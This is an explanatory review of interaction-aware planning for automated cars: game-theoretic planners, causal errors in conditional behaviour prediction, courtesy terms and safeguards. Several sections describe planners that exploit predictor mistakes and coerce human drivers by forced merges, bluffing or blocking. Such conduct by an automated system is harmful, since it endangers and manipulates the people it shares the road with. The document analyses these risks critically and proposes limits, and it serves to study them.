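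Whatever the social value orientation angle, the other person's reward has to reflect how the maneuver affects them. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives the example of an automated car that passes through a slower vehicle's blind spot and cuts in ahead of it. The automated car may correctly estimate that the gap is safe, but the people in the slower vehicle may still be frightened. If the car used its own risk estimate for both sides, it would not account for their fear, even at 45 degrees, where both rewards are weighted equally.

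If passengers can adjust the angle, engineers should limit its range. At 0 degrees, the car gives no weight to frightening someone else as long as its own passengers are comfortable, and below 0 it would count delaying other people as a benefit. A range of about 20 to 45 degrees would still allow noticeably different styles, with the minimum safety margin fixed separately.

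## Planning that counts on other drivers' responses

A car can predict other drivers accurately and still get stuck if its planner ignores how they would respond to it. Many planners work in two stages: one module predicts where other vehicles will go, and another plans around those paths as if they were fixed. According to Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, treating drivers as moving obstacles can make a car too cautious and sometimes unsafe. Roboticists call the extreme case the "frozen robot" problem, in which every path looks blocked, so the robot doesn't move.

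Suppose an automated car is on a ramp beside traffic moving at 20 m/s, with 25 metres of clear road between vehicles. To merge with one second of headway in front and behind, it needs 45 metres, including its own length. If it predicts that every driver will keep their speed, it expects no gap to be big enough and waits until it reaches the end of the ramp. A more accurate predictor wouldn't help much, because the prediction is mostly right when the car shows no sign of merging, as few drivers then open a gap for it.

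### The same merge with and without a response

Suppose merging gains the car 5 if the driver behind the gap brakes and loses 100 if they don't, while waiting gains 0. Merging is then worthwhile only if the probability that the driver brakes is above 100/105, or about 95%.

The driver's penalty for braking is 1. The penalty for holding speed is 0 if the car waits and 6 if it merges. Under the noisily rational formula, the driver therefore brakes 27% of the time if the car waits and 99.3% of the time if it merges. These penalties are on a different scale from the car's because their size also reflects how reliably the driver chooses the option with the lower penalty.

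| How the planner models the driver | Chance of braking if the car merges | Value of merging |
|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacle, as if the car had waited | 27% | −71.8 |
| Responds to the merge | 99.3% | +4.3 |
| Responds, but one driver in ten doesn't notice | 92% | −3.3 |

Modeling the response changes the best plan from waiting to merging. But waiting is better again once more than about 6% of drivers fail to notice the car, because the penalty for a crash is 20 times the reward for a successful merge.

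### Optimizing through the driver's response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that does this for continuous steering and acceleration. In her dissertation, Sadigh describes the full problem as a game between two players who don't know each other's rewards. She set that version aside because no known method could solve it for continuous motion, and because people don't work out game solutions in everyday tasks. The simpler version has five steps:

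1. Learn the driver's reward with inverse reinforcement learning. The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator.
2. For any plan c that the car might follow over the next few moments, predict the driver's best response, meaning the motion d that scores highest on their reward:

   d\*(c) = the d that maximizes R_driver(c, d)

3. Choose the car's plan by its reward after the driver has responded:

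   c\* = the c that maximizes R_car(c, d\*(c))

4. Search for that plan by following the slope of the car's reward.
5. Carry out only the first action, observe what the driver really does, and plan again.

Steps 2 and 3 make this a nested optimization, since each plan the car considers requires solving the driver's problem too. The slope in step 4 has two parts:

dR_car/dc = ∂R_car/∂c + (∂R_car/∂d) · (∂d\*/∂c)

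The first part is the direct effect of changing the plan. The second is the influence term, the effect that comes through the driver's response. To compute it, the planner needs to know how d\* shifts when c changes. At the driver's best response the slope of their own reward is zero, and it must stay zero as c changes, which gives

∂d\*/∂c = −[∂²R_driver/∂d²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_driver/∂d∂c

In a simple example, the car moves over by c metres, the driver brakes at d m/s², and the driver's reward is −d² − (2c − d)². The first term penalises braking, and the second penalises braking too little for a car that is moving in. The reward's second derivative with respect to d is −4 and its mixed derivative with respect to c and d is 4, so ∂d\*/∂c is 1, and each extra 0.1 metres makes the driver brake 0.1 m/s² harder. If moving over lowers the car's reward by 2 units per metre and the driver's braking raises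 it by 3 units per m/s², the direct effect is −2 and the influence term is +3. The total is +1, so the car moves over, whereas it would stay in its lane without the influence term.

The method assumes that the driver reacts to the car's plan but doesn't reason about it. A real driver who sees a car about to cut in may speed up to close the gap, hoping to keep it out, and the model can't represent this. The method also assumes that the driver knows exactly what the car will do over the planning horizon. Sadigh defends this by arguing that people can extrapolate a car's motion over a very short time, but she accepts that the model would fail with an adversarial driver. The prediction also depends on how good the learned reward is, and Siebinga and colleagues' rebuilt version of this driver model did badly on real lane changes.

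### Merging, blocking and backing up

In the simplest demonstration, from a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, the car changes lanes. It merges behind the other driver if it treats them as a moving obstacle, and ahead of them if it predicts that they will brake.

The researchers then rewarded the car for particular effects on the driver, without programming any maneuver to produce them:

| Added to the car's reward | What the planner found |
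|---|---|
| A penalty on the square of the driver's speed | Merge in front of the driver so that they brake |
| A reward for the driver being further left, or further right | Straddle two lanes so that the driver takes the third |
| A reward for the driver crossing the intersection first | Back up slightly so that the driver goes |

Backing up is the most interesting of these because it looks like a signal, although nothing in the program represents communication. The planner backs the car up because the modeled driver has more reason to go first when the car is further from the intersection.

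Ten people with at least two years of driving experience then drove against the planner, using a steering wheel and pedals in an overhead-view simulator. In the control condition, the automated car's reward covered only ordinary aims such as speed and avoiding collisions. In the experimental condition, the reward also included one of the effects in the table.

All three effects appeared. Participants drove significantly slower when the car was rewarded for slowing them (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < .0001). They also moved left or right as intended (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < .0001), and more of them crossed the intersection first (χ² = 106.41, p < .0001). Their speeds changed in the direction the model predicted but did not match its predictions exactly.

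With only ten participants, an F-test with 160 degrees of freedom must treat many measurements from each person as independent, so the first two p-values are too small. The effects are probably still real, since almost anyone slows down when a car pulls in front of them. The study's contribution is to show that a planner can find such maneuvers by itself, using a reward learned from one other person. It didn't measure whether influencing people gets the car to its destination sooner or more safely. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, the 2018 journal version by Sadigh and colleagues, reports that the planner is more efficient than one that treats people as moving obstacles.

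### Who moves first

The 2016 planner models the interaction as a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, in which the car commits to a plan and the driver chooses the best response to it. Fisac and colleagues point out that the moving-obstacle approach has the same structure with the roles reversed, because the driver commits and the car adapts.

In a simultaneous game, where neither road user chooses first, the merge has two equilibria, like the left turn. Either the car merges and the driver brakes, or the car waits and the driver holds their speed. A leader-follower planner always picks the first equilibrium, and a moving-obstacle planner always picks the second.

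When an iterative solver alternates between the car's and the other driver's best responses, who goes first depends on the starting guess. The car ends up waiting if the initial guess is that the other driver will hold their speed, and merging if the guess is that they will brake.

### A coarse game for the long view

The 2016 method plans only a moment ahead, but overtaking takes several seconds. Fisac and colleagues therefore split the problem in two. Sadigh and Dragan worked on both papers, so in the later one they were partly criticizing their own method.

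The upper level is a "strategic" game that covers five seconds in half-second steps. At each step the car acts and the driver responds according to the noisily rational formula, without needing to know the rest of the car's plan. The program works backwards from the last step, calculating how good each situation is for each road user. The lower level, a "tactical" planner, plans half a second of detailed motion and adds the strategic value of the situation where that motion ends to the motion's score.

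A full description of the two vehicles has eight variables. With just 20 values for each, that would be 25.6 billion situations. Fisac and colleagues reduced it to three variables (relative position, relative speed and the car's lane position) by assuming that the other driver stays in their lane, which left 73,831 situations. A version that let the other driver change lanes had 226,800. They computed the values for both versions in advance, so the car only has to look them up as it drives, but each kind of road needs its own table. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, and they considered only one other driver.

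They tested the planner in three highway simulations with a simulated driver:

| Task | Half-second planner alone | With the strategic game |
|---|---|---|
| Merge from ahead of the driver | Merges slowly | Merges quickly |
| Merge from behind the driver | Passes but never merges | Passes and merges |
| Overtake from the same lane | Speeds up, then brakes and stays behind | Overtakes |

Planning further ahead explains only part of this improvement. When the researchers extended the tactical planner to two seconds and started its search from several different plans, it became too slow for real-time use and still didn't overtake. When a driver held a steady 24 m/s, the car had to brake abruptly because it had predicted at every step that the driver would accelerate out of its way.

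Fisac and colleagues had a worse problem when they included the influence term in the tactical planner. The car merged before it had fully passed the driver's car and hit it. In other situations the term made no difference, and it took a lot of computation, so they left it out and used alternating best responses for the short-range plan. This result comes from a few simulated scenes, but it fits what Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) observed more generally in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, that cars go from too conservative to too aggressive as their optimization improves.

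The hierarchical planner is not especially gentle either. In the version that let the driver change lanes, the car first closed in from behind to pressure them into moving over, and went around only if they stayed in the lane. Its designers had written the car's objective to favor being ahead of the driver, and they point out that the objective determines how aggressive the car is.

In the noisily rational formula, multiplying the driver's rewards by a number below 1 makes the predicted driver less reliable. With a multiplier below 0.3, the car stopped overtaking. In the merge example, a multiplier of 0.3 lowers the chance that the driver brakes from 99.3% to 82%, and the value of merging from +4.3 to −14.2. Engineers can therefore make a car more cautious around drivers it predicts badly without changing the car's own rewards.

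### Predicting with a network, planning for everyone

A neural network trained on recorded traffic can also predict other drivers' responses. The planner gives it a candidate plan for the car, and the network predicts how the other vehicles will move if the car follows that plan. The drawback is that the network must make a new prediction for every candidate.

Chen, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, a paper from NVIDIA, reduce this to one prediction. The network first predicts what everyone would do if the car had no effect on them. An optimizer then plans motions for the car and the six nearest road users together, minimizing

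η_car · (departure from the car's route + its acceleration and jerk) + η_others · (departure from the predicted paths + their acceleration and jerk)

subject to avoiding collisions. The car can therefore plan on another vehicle slowing down or moving aside, at a price. A larger η_car makes the car more selfish. Since this kind of optimizer tends to settle on whatever maneuver it starts with, the program starts it from up to six different ones, such as staying behind a vehicle or passing it on one side.

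They compared three planners in 50 simulated scenes from Boston. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The times are for one planning cycle.

| Planner | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Progress | Overall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint planning | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.35 s |
| Same optimizer, others as moving obstacles | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.10 s |
| Sampled plans, one prediction for each | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.70 s |

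The moving-obstacle planner made the most progress and had the most collisions, the opposite of how a frozen robot behaves. Chen and colleagues suspect that it overreacted when nearby vehicles' predicted paths sometimes left it no safe plan. Their optimizer may break its collision limits for a penalty when it can't satisfy them, so a blocked car could keep moving where a stricter optimizer would have stopped it. The moving-obstacle approach can evidently make a car either timid or dangerous, depending on what the planner does when it finds no gap.

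The sampling planner provides the clearest evidence that modeling other drivers' responses helps. Its overall score fell from 0.71 to 0.64 when its predictions stopped depending on the car's plan and nothing else changed. The joint planner's larger lead also reflects its finer optimization and varied starting maneuvers.

The table understates the planner's solving time because it includes only one starting maneuver. Solving for six in turn would take about 1.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 15 metres. Chen and colleagues expect the planner to be fast enough if it solves for all six in parallel.

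More seriously, the optimizer never checks whether the other driver would choose the motion it has planned for them. In the merge example, braking has a cost of 1 for the driver and merging has a gain of 5 for the car, so a joint plan has the car merge unless the driver's cost has more than five times the weight of the car's gain. Merging is then worthwhile overall, but the driver may still not brake. Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand and acknowledge that the planned responses have no statistical basis. Checking those responses would require data on how the same drivers would have reacted to a different maneuver, which traffic recordings don't contain.

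| Approach | Assumption about the other driver | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacle | Keeps to the predicted path | One prediction and one small optimization |
| Leader-follower, 2016 | Responds to the car's whole short plan | Close to real time with one driver |
| Hierarchical game | Responds to each action as it happens | Large tables in advance, then quick look-ups |
| Alternating best responses | Adjusts until neither would change | Cheap rounds, but possibly many of them |
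| Network prediction for each plan | Responds as drivers in the training data did | One prediction per candidate plan |
| Joint planning | Accepts a share of the cost | One prediction and a large optimization |

### Rearranging traffic

If an automated car can get a driver to change lanes, many such cars could rearrange the traffic on a highway. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) examines how much this could increase the road's capacity. In the paper's model, an automated car can follow another automated car closely, but every other pair of vehicles needs a longer gap. A road therefore holds more cars when the automated ones drive one behind another.

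Let L be the length of a car, h the long gap, s the short gap and α the share of cars that are automated. The average space per car is

- random order: L + h − α²(h − s)
- automated cars together: L + h − α(h − s)

The α² appears because in random order, both a car and the one ahead of it are automated with probability α². Lazar and colleagues' realistic example has L = 4, h = 30 and s = 11, which gives these figures in metres:

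| Share automated | Random order | Automated cars together | Gain in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.8 | 32.1 | 5% |
| 50% | 29.3 | 24.5 | 19% |
| 60% | 27.2 | 22.6 | 20% |
| 90% | 18.6 | 16.9 | 10% |

The gain can never exceed a factor of two, and reaching that limit would require cars with no length and no gap between them. Even a 20% gain in capacity could matter a lot on a crowded road. It would cut congestion delay by about half under a standard formula in which that delay rises with the fourth power of traffic divided by capacity.

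To get there, the automated cars first move into their assigned lanes. If a human driver is behind an automated car in a lane reserved for automated cars, that car then slows down until the driver moves to the right. Finally, the remaining automated cars group together in the mixed lane. The cars use the 2016 planner for these interactions, and each considers its influence on only one driver at a time.

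Lazar and colleagues simulated 20 vehicles on a two-lane road. Capacity was generally between the values for random and best vehicle order, closer to the best when few cars were automated and closer to random when many were. The computation ran on a four-processor cluster and used up to 36 gigabytes of memory.

The simulated drivers all maximized a learned reward, so the simulation can't show how many real drivers would change lanes, or how many would brake hard, get angry or move back afterwards. The calculated capacity also applies only once all the vehicles are in place. Cars that slow down on purpose in dense traffic delay everyone behind them, and they would have to keep doing it because vehicles constantly join and leave a highway. The calculation doesn't subtract that delay, so 20% is best treated as an upper limit.

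### Use in cars on the road

There is little public evidence about whether cars in service plan this way. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, written around 2020, Sadigh said that the industry usually overlooked cars' influence on human drivers and treated those drivers as disturbances, like moving obstacles. She was arguing for planning that uses this influence and didn't cite any company's planner, and practice may well have changed since. The experiments described here don't answer the question either, because the 2016 planner was tested with real people only in a simulator, and the hierarchical, joint and traffic-arranging planners were tested in simulations without human drivers.

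A car can rely on other drivers' responses without calculating them, so watching it in traffic wouldn't show whether it calculates them. People often start to merge before the gap is big enough and count on someone to make room. A policy trained on recordings of human driving could learn to do the same without modeling why the other driver brakes.

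## How a car can exploit the people it predicts

A planner that relies on other drivers to respond can cause a crash if it overestimates how likely they are to brake. Even if it predicts the braking correctly, it can exploit drivers by merging in front of them, since they would rather lose a few seconds than have a collision.

In the merge example, the car gains 5 by merging if the driver behind the gap brakes, and loses 100 if they don't. It gains nothing by waiting.

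| | Chance that the driver brakes | Value of merging |
|---|---|---|
| What the car predicts | 99% | +3.95 |
| Break-even | about 95% | 0 |
| What drivers really do | 90% | −5.5 |

An error of nine percentage points would look small in most tests of a predictor, but here it makes a bad merge look good. If 99% is correct, the merge is good for the car, but the driver behind still has to brake for a car that could have waited. The car's reward doesn't include that effect.

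### Why planners find a predictor's mistakes

A candidate motion can get a high score because it is a good plan or because a prediction error inflated its score. The planner picks the highest-scoring motion either way, so it tends to pick motions with inflated scores.

Suppose drivers would brake 90% of the time for any merge the car could make. The predictor correctly gives 90% for most merges, but for one in 25, at random, it gives 99%. The car should wait at 90%, but it goes ahead when the prediction is 99%. If it considers only one merge, it wrongly goes ahead 4% of the time. If it considers 20, at least one has the wrong prediction 56% of the time, and with 100 the figure is 98%. Similar merges tend to share errors, so the real risk would grow more slowly. But every merge the car makes in this example rests on a wrong prediction, even though 96% of the predictions are right. Engineers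 should therefore check the predictions behind the merges the car made, as well as the average over all predictions.

The mistakes are likely to be largest for maneuvers that people rarely attempt. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, explain that a learned model of traffic makes arbitrary predictions away from its training data, and that training inside the model can push the policy toward whichever of those predictions look good. In real traffic, the policy would try the bad plan and the result would correct the model, but a fixed set of recordings cannot provide that correction.

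As a safeguard, they penalize the policy when the model's predictions are uncertain. They run the model several times with different random parts of the network switched off, measure how much the predictions vary, and add that variation to the policy's training loss. They trained on 45 minutes of Interstate 80 traffic, with about 5,600 cars, and report that the penalty substantially improved the driving. In their test, the other cars followed their recorded paths and never reacted, so a policy that relied on other drivers to brake would have crashed.

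The penalty only catches errors on which the runs disagree. If the recordings are misleading in a consistent way, all the runs will probably give the same wrong answer.

### Treating a planned merge as evidence

A predictor that learns from recordings how drivers respond to a car's plan can make consistent errors. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 18 years' worth of driving. For 95% of the training examples, they gave it one car's real future path and had it predict the paths of the others. Giving it that path reduced the average prediction error by about 10%.

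A planner can give such a network a candidate plan in place of the real path. But people usually merge after they see the driver behind slow down, so a merge in the recordings is evidence that the driver had already yielded. The network treats a planned merge the same way, although nobody has yielded to the car yet.

The table shows how this could produce a prediction of 99% when the true figure is 90%. The 1,000 encounters in it are invented, and failed merges are far more common among them than in real traffic.

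| Driver behind the gap | Encounters | Merges in the recordings | Braking in those merges | Braking if the car always merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eases off early | 800 | 720 | 720 | 800 |
| Brakes only once someone moves in | 100 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Doesn't brake | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 730 | 725 (99%) | 900 (90%) |

In formulas, the predictor learns the first of these quantities and the planner needs the second:

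P(brakes | merge) = Σ P(brakes | merge, type) × P(type | merge)

P(brakes | do(merge)) = Σ P(brakes | merge, type) × P(type)

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and means someone imposes the merge instead of observing it. Only the last factor differs. Drivers who ease off early make up 99% of the recorded merges but only 80% of the drivers the car will meet.

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, call this overly confident anticipation. The prediction is in effect for a driver who knows the car's plan in advance. They demonstrate the problem with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car travels at 8 m/s, and the automated car speeds up from 5 to 10 m/s to go first. According to the conditional prediction, the human always yields and the cars never collide. In the simulation itself, the human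 sometimes doesn't yield, and otherwise brakes much later than predicted.

Their remedy is to predict under intervention. The network predicts the other driver one step at a time, and each step can depend only on what the car has done so far. In the table, the first step gives an 80% chance that the driver eases off, whatever the car plans to do next. Half of the remaining 20% brake once the car moves in, so the second step brings the total to the correct 90%.

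Tang and colleagues applied this to Trajectron++, an existing prediction network, using recorded city traffic. One of its inputs summarized the car's whole six-second plan at once, so they removed that input and kept the one that supplied the plan step by step. The table shows errors for the best of six predicted paths, and lower is better in every column.

| What the network receives | Likelihood score | Average error | Error at the end |
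|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 1.86 | 1.73 m | 4.02 m |
| Whole plan at once | 1.61 | 1.61 m | 3.76 m |
| Plan step by step | 1.77 | 1.61 m | 3.72 m |

Giving the predictor the whole plan improved its likelihood score by 13.4%, while revealing the plan step by step improved it by only 4.8%. A team that ranked predictors by this score would therefore choose the flawed one. *MotionLM* (2023) reports a similar pattern with a different network, whose main accuracy measure improved by 8.2% and 3.7%, respectively. In both cases, more than half of the apparent benefit came from information that no driver would have had. The same is probably true of some of the 10% improvement that Tolstaya and colleagues found, since their network also received the whole path at once.

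*MotionLM* also gives an example in which an automated car, stopped behind another vehicle, considers driving forward into the space that vehicle occupies. In recordings, a following car moves off when the one ahead does, so the flawed prediction is that the vehicle ahead will move out of the way. The plan looks safe, but the car would hit the vehicle ahead.

Accuracy scores don't reveal the problem, so Tang and colleagues propose a separate test that measures how much the later parts of the car's plan improve predictions of the first two seconds, when they should not help at all. In the original network, each of the two later parts helped about a third as much as the first part, and after the change they contributed practically nothing. But the average effects were only about a centimetre. Tang and colleagues point out that highly interactive scenes are a small proportion of traffic, and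 that the consequences are hard to measure without driving. A wrong prediction also doesn't always lead to a wrong plan. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a driving network's plan sometimes stayed close to the human's even when its internal predictions of other vehicles were inaccurate.

Some misleading patterns remain even with step-by-step prediction. If human drivers merge after someone waves them in, and the car's sensors can't detect the wave, the recordings will still make merging look too safe. *MotionLM* acknowledges that recordings alone can't generally show the effect of an intervention, because of hidden causes like this. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the same point about current driving models. Tang and colleagues also want a detector for plans unlike anything in the training data, so that the planner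 can't exploit the predictor on such plans.

Some recent planners already use networks that predict one step at a time. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a planner was safer and more efficient in simulation than one that predicts first and plans afterwards. *INTERACT* (2026) adapts an existing network to predict one step at a time without retraining it. According to that paper, accurate prediction has so far brought only marginal benefit to interactive planning, partly because most predictors ignore the car's plan.

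### Profiting from a correct prediction

Better prediction doesn't help the driver who has to brake, and it may make things worse for the people who yield most reliably, because the car would cut them off most often. Suppose the car can tell that one driver would brake 99% of the time and another 90%. It merges in front of the first, for an expected gain of 3.95, and waits for the second.

Sun and colleagues propose adding a courtesy term to the car's cost in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*:

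total cost = own cost + λ × max(0, driver's cost under the plan − driver's cost in a baseline)

The baseline is what the driver's cost would have been in some alternative situation, and λ is the weight on courtesy. The car incurs a penalty for making the driver worse off than in the baseline but gets no reward for making them better off. The researchers justify this with the finding from psychology that people mind losses more than they value equal gains.

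Suppose the merge costs the driver behind 4 on the car's scale, compared with driving on undisturbed.

| Weight λ | Value of merging |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 |
| 1 | −0.05 |
| 2 | −4.05 |

A weight of about 1 is enough to make the car wait. This weight is equivalent to a social value orientation of 45 degrees as long as the driver is no better off than in the baseline.

In Sun and colleagues' simulations, a higher weight on courtesy made the car leave more room when it merged in front of another driver. When the other driver was going slightly faster, the car with the courtesy term merged behind them. It also waited to turn left until an oncoming driver had passed, while the car without the term turned at once and made the driver brake.

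These results don't depend much on the baseline, because the driver would have continued undisturbed in any reasonable alternative. The choice of baseline matters when a human wants to turn right onto a road where the automated car is approaching from the left. Suppose the human's penalty is 4 for waiting and 0 for going first.

| Baseline | Human's cost in the baseline | Courtesy cost if the car goes first | What the courteous car did |
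|---|---|---|---|
| The car isn't there | 0 | 4 | Slowed down |
| The car helps as much as it can | 0 | 4 | Slowed down |
| The car keeps doing what it was doing | 4 | 0 | Went first |

The third baseline seems closest to ordinary traffic rules here, since the turning driver normally has to give way. But the program updates this baseline at every step, so a car that squeezes someone gradually is always compared with how it was driving a moment earlier, and much of the burden could go unpenalized. The first baseline avoids this but can count too much against the car. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) also compares traffic with and without the car and attributes the whole difference to it, although it acknowledges that a driver may be braking for someone three cars ahead.

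The second baseline can make the car considerate to one person at another's expense. In one simulation, the car backed up to block a third vehicle so that the human could pass undisturbed. Sun and colleagues say this may not be practical on real roads.

They also tested whether the courtesy term helps explain how people drive. Using inverse reinforcement learning, they trained one model with the term and one without it on 100 of 153 lane changes from Interstate 80. On the other 53, the model with the term produced paths that were closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. These lane changes were not in the training data, so the improvement isn't just the result of an extra parameter. However, some of the improvement may reflect danger instead of courtesy, as with Huang and colleagues' similar feature.

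The fitted weights would be a poor basis for setting λ. Adding the courtesy term lowered the weight on speed from about 20,800 to 196 and raised the weight on smooth acceleration from 580 to 67,000. The features evidently overlap so much that their weights can't be estimated separately from the data.

Sun and colleagues have a more basic doubt about inverse reinforcement learning, which shows how considerate people are but not necessarily how considerate a car should be. They suggest that designers might give courtesy a higher weight than human drivers do, particularly in a car with no passengers. They leave open how to set that weight and how to be courteous to many people at once.

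### Safeguards and what they cost

A courtesy term doesn't protect against a wrong prediction, so the car also needs limits that hold when drivers don't respond as expected. The simplest is to allow only plans that avoid a collision even if nobody reacts. The car can still merge under this rule if its speed is close enough to the traffic's. Suppose it merges at 17 m/s in front of a driver at 20 m/s and speeds up by 1 m/s every second. The driver gains 4.5 metres on it before their speeds match, so a 10-metre gap behind the car is enough to avoid a crash without any braking, provided the vehicle ahead keeps its speed. If the car merged at 12 m/s, the driver would gain 32 metres, more than the whole 25-metre gap in the ramp example, so the car would have to wait.

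How much the limit restricts the car depends on what counts as the worst case. If the worst case is that the driver behind speeds up as fast as the car does, their speeds never match, and the car could hardly ever merge in dense traffic. The limit also permits merges that most people would resent. In the first case, the driver ends up 5.5 metres behind the car at 20 m/s, a headway of about 0.3 seconds.

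Another safeguard is to lower the car's confidence in its driver model when a driver does something unexpected. In the merge example, the model predicts a 99.3% chance that the driver will brake, but only 82% if it assumes a less reliable driver. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the driver is the more reliable kind, which makes merging worth about +2.5. The car first makes a small, harmless move toward the lane. The model gives each kind of driver the same chance of braking for this move as for the merge, but the driver doesn't slow down. The car's confidence that the driver is the more reliable kind falls to 25%, and merging is now worth −9.6, so it waits.

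*Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a planner that influences other vehicles and uses a Bayesian confidence estimate to regulate its own driving. It did significantly better than existing planners in simulated interactive traffic. Any such method makes the car more cautious only after another driver behaves unexpectedly, so if the car goes straight into a tight merge, the first sign of a wrong prediction may be a crash. The car can also become too cautious around a driver who was briefly slow to react.

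Engineers can also limit how much the car imposes on other people. The penalty in Chen and colleagues' joint planner is only a loose limit, because a large enough gain to the car can outweigh it. A fixed cap on the braking the car causes would hold however large the gain. If the car merges at 15 m/s and stays at that speed, a driver 10 metres behind at 20 m/s has to brake at 1.25 m/s² or more, while one 20 metres behind needs only about 0.6 m/s². A cap of 1.1 m/s² would allow only the second merge. This cap seems reasonable because it is roughly the strongest braking that the typical participant in de Winkel and colleagues' comfort experiment still rated "so-so".

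Each of these limits makes the car wait more often, which forces the vehicles behind it on the ramp to stop too. A cap on braking seems to be the best tradeoff of the three for ordinary merges, since the car can often meet it by matching the traffic's speed before it merges.

### Simulated drivers and real roads

None of these studies documents a road crash in which a planner relied on someone to brake. Tang and colleagues' collisions and Sun and colleagues' forced braking happened in simulation, with drivers controlled by formulas. The strongest evidence from real people is the 2016 simulator experiment by Sadigh and colleagues, in which ten participants slowed down for a car that was rewarded for slowing them.

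Confirming a case on the road would require the car's own records. Suppose that before each of 100 merges, the car predicted a 99% chance that the other driver would brake. About one driver should then have failed to brake, or about ten if the true chance was 90%. Engineers could check this without waiting for crashes by counting how often the car had to abandon a merge or speed up to avoid a crash.

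Planners can also benefit from the habits of simulated drivers. *nuPlan-R* (2025) retested several planners after replacing drivers who followed a standard car-following formula with drivers that a neural network had learned from recordings. On the hardest scenes, the scores of two leading planners changed places:

| Planner | With formula-based drivers | With learned drivers |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, based on rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
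| PlanTF, learned from data | 60.3 | 73.4 |

This shows that a good score can depend on which simulated drivers share the road, though it doesn't prove that PDM-Closed was exploiting the formula. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, 2025) recommends learned drivers as the new standard for this benchmark. These networks also need checking, because the recordings they are trained on contain few cars that behave oddly. *ReactSim-Bench* tests how well simulated drivers respond in 2,636 scenes where the automated car departs from what the recorded car did.

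### When influence becomes manipulation

Drivers influence each other all the time, and a car that never did so would be very hard to share a road with. A turn signal, for example, is meant to change what other people do. But some ways of influencing other drivers are objectionable. To identify them, it helps to ask whether the maneuver would still work if the other driver knew its purpose, and whether that driver can safely refuse.

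| Maneuver | Works if the driver knows the aim | Driver can safely refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and wait for a gap | Yes | Yes |
| Back up at an intersection so that the other driver goes first | Yes | Yes |
| Edge over only to see how the driver reacts | Probably not | Usually |
| Merge into a gap that is too small | Yes | No |

The first two are ordinary signaling. Edging over without planning to merge is a bluff, and drivers who knew that would have little reason to respond. It is mildly manipulative, though it may be justified if it prevents a worse mistake later. The forced merge is not deceptive, since the car does what it appears to be doing, but it is closer to coercion because the driver's only alternative is a crash.

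Two simulations in Wang and colleagues' 2023 paper on probing show how much the method matters even when the aim is to help. In the first, the automated car has learned by probing that the driver stuck behind it wants to go faster, so it slows down to block them next to a gap in the other lane. The driver changes lanes and ends up 20% faster. In the second, both vehicles have to leave a lane that is ending. The car estimates how much headway the driver wants, merges first, and then slows down to open a gap of that size.

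The second maneuver gives the driver a new option they can ignore, while the first makes their current lane worse until they leave it. Wang and colleagues argue that many drivers don't think to change lanes unless something blocks them, and this driver did gain. But the driver was already stuck behind the automated car, which could have offered much the same benefit by speeding up or changing lanes itself. The blocking also disturbed the surrounding traffic, which gained nothing.

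Human drivers also bluff, block and force their way in, and a car that never did might wait much longer than they do. This is a good argument against banning influence altogether, but a weaker one for letting cars do everything people do. A person who forces a merge bears the risk themselves and can only guess how the other driver will react. A planner can measure reactions more precisely, and if a manufacturer installs it in thousands of cars, they will all find the same drivers to cut in on.

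Even if a planner has no intention to deceive, engineers choose its reward and can test what it does. They could score each plan a second time with a simulated driver who knows the car's real goal. If a plan scores much lower with that driver, it probably depends on misleading people. A forced merge would pass this test, so the car would still need a limit on how hard it can make others brake.

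## How drivers change their behavior around automated cars

Drivers can also exploit an automated car. Most driver models used in planners come from recordings of people driving among other people. These models may fail once drivers can recognize an automated car and have learned how it behaves.

Suppose a driver at a side road could pull out in front of an approaching car. If that car slows down, the driver saves 5 seconds. If it doesn't, the driver has to brake hard, which they dislike as much as a 20-second delay. Pulling out is worthwhile only if the other car is more than 80% likely to slow down. If human drivers slow down 60% of the time, this driver waits, as a model fitted to human traffic would predict. If automated cars always slow down, the driver should always pull out in front of them, even though the driver's reward weights haven't changed.

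A driver has to recognize an automated car before changing how they behave around it. If 5% of traffic is automated but looks like the rest, the overall chance that a car slows down rises only from 60% to 62%, so the driver keeps waiting. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, in *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles*, say that both recognizability and driving style influence how people behave around automated cars.

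### Cooperating with a machine

People may also care less about delaying a machine. LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021) describes nine online experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Participants expected artificial agents to be as cooperative as humans, but they took advantage of the agents' cooperation more often than humans' and reported little guilt.

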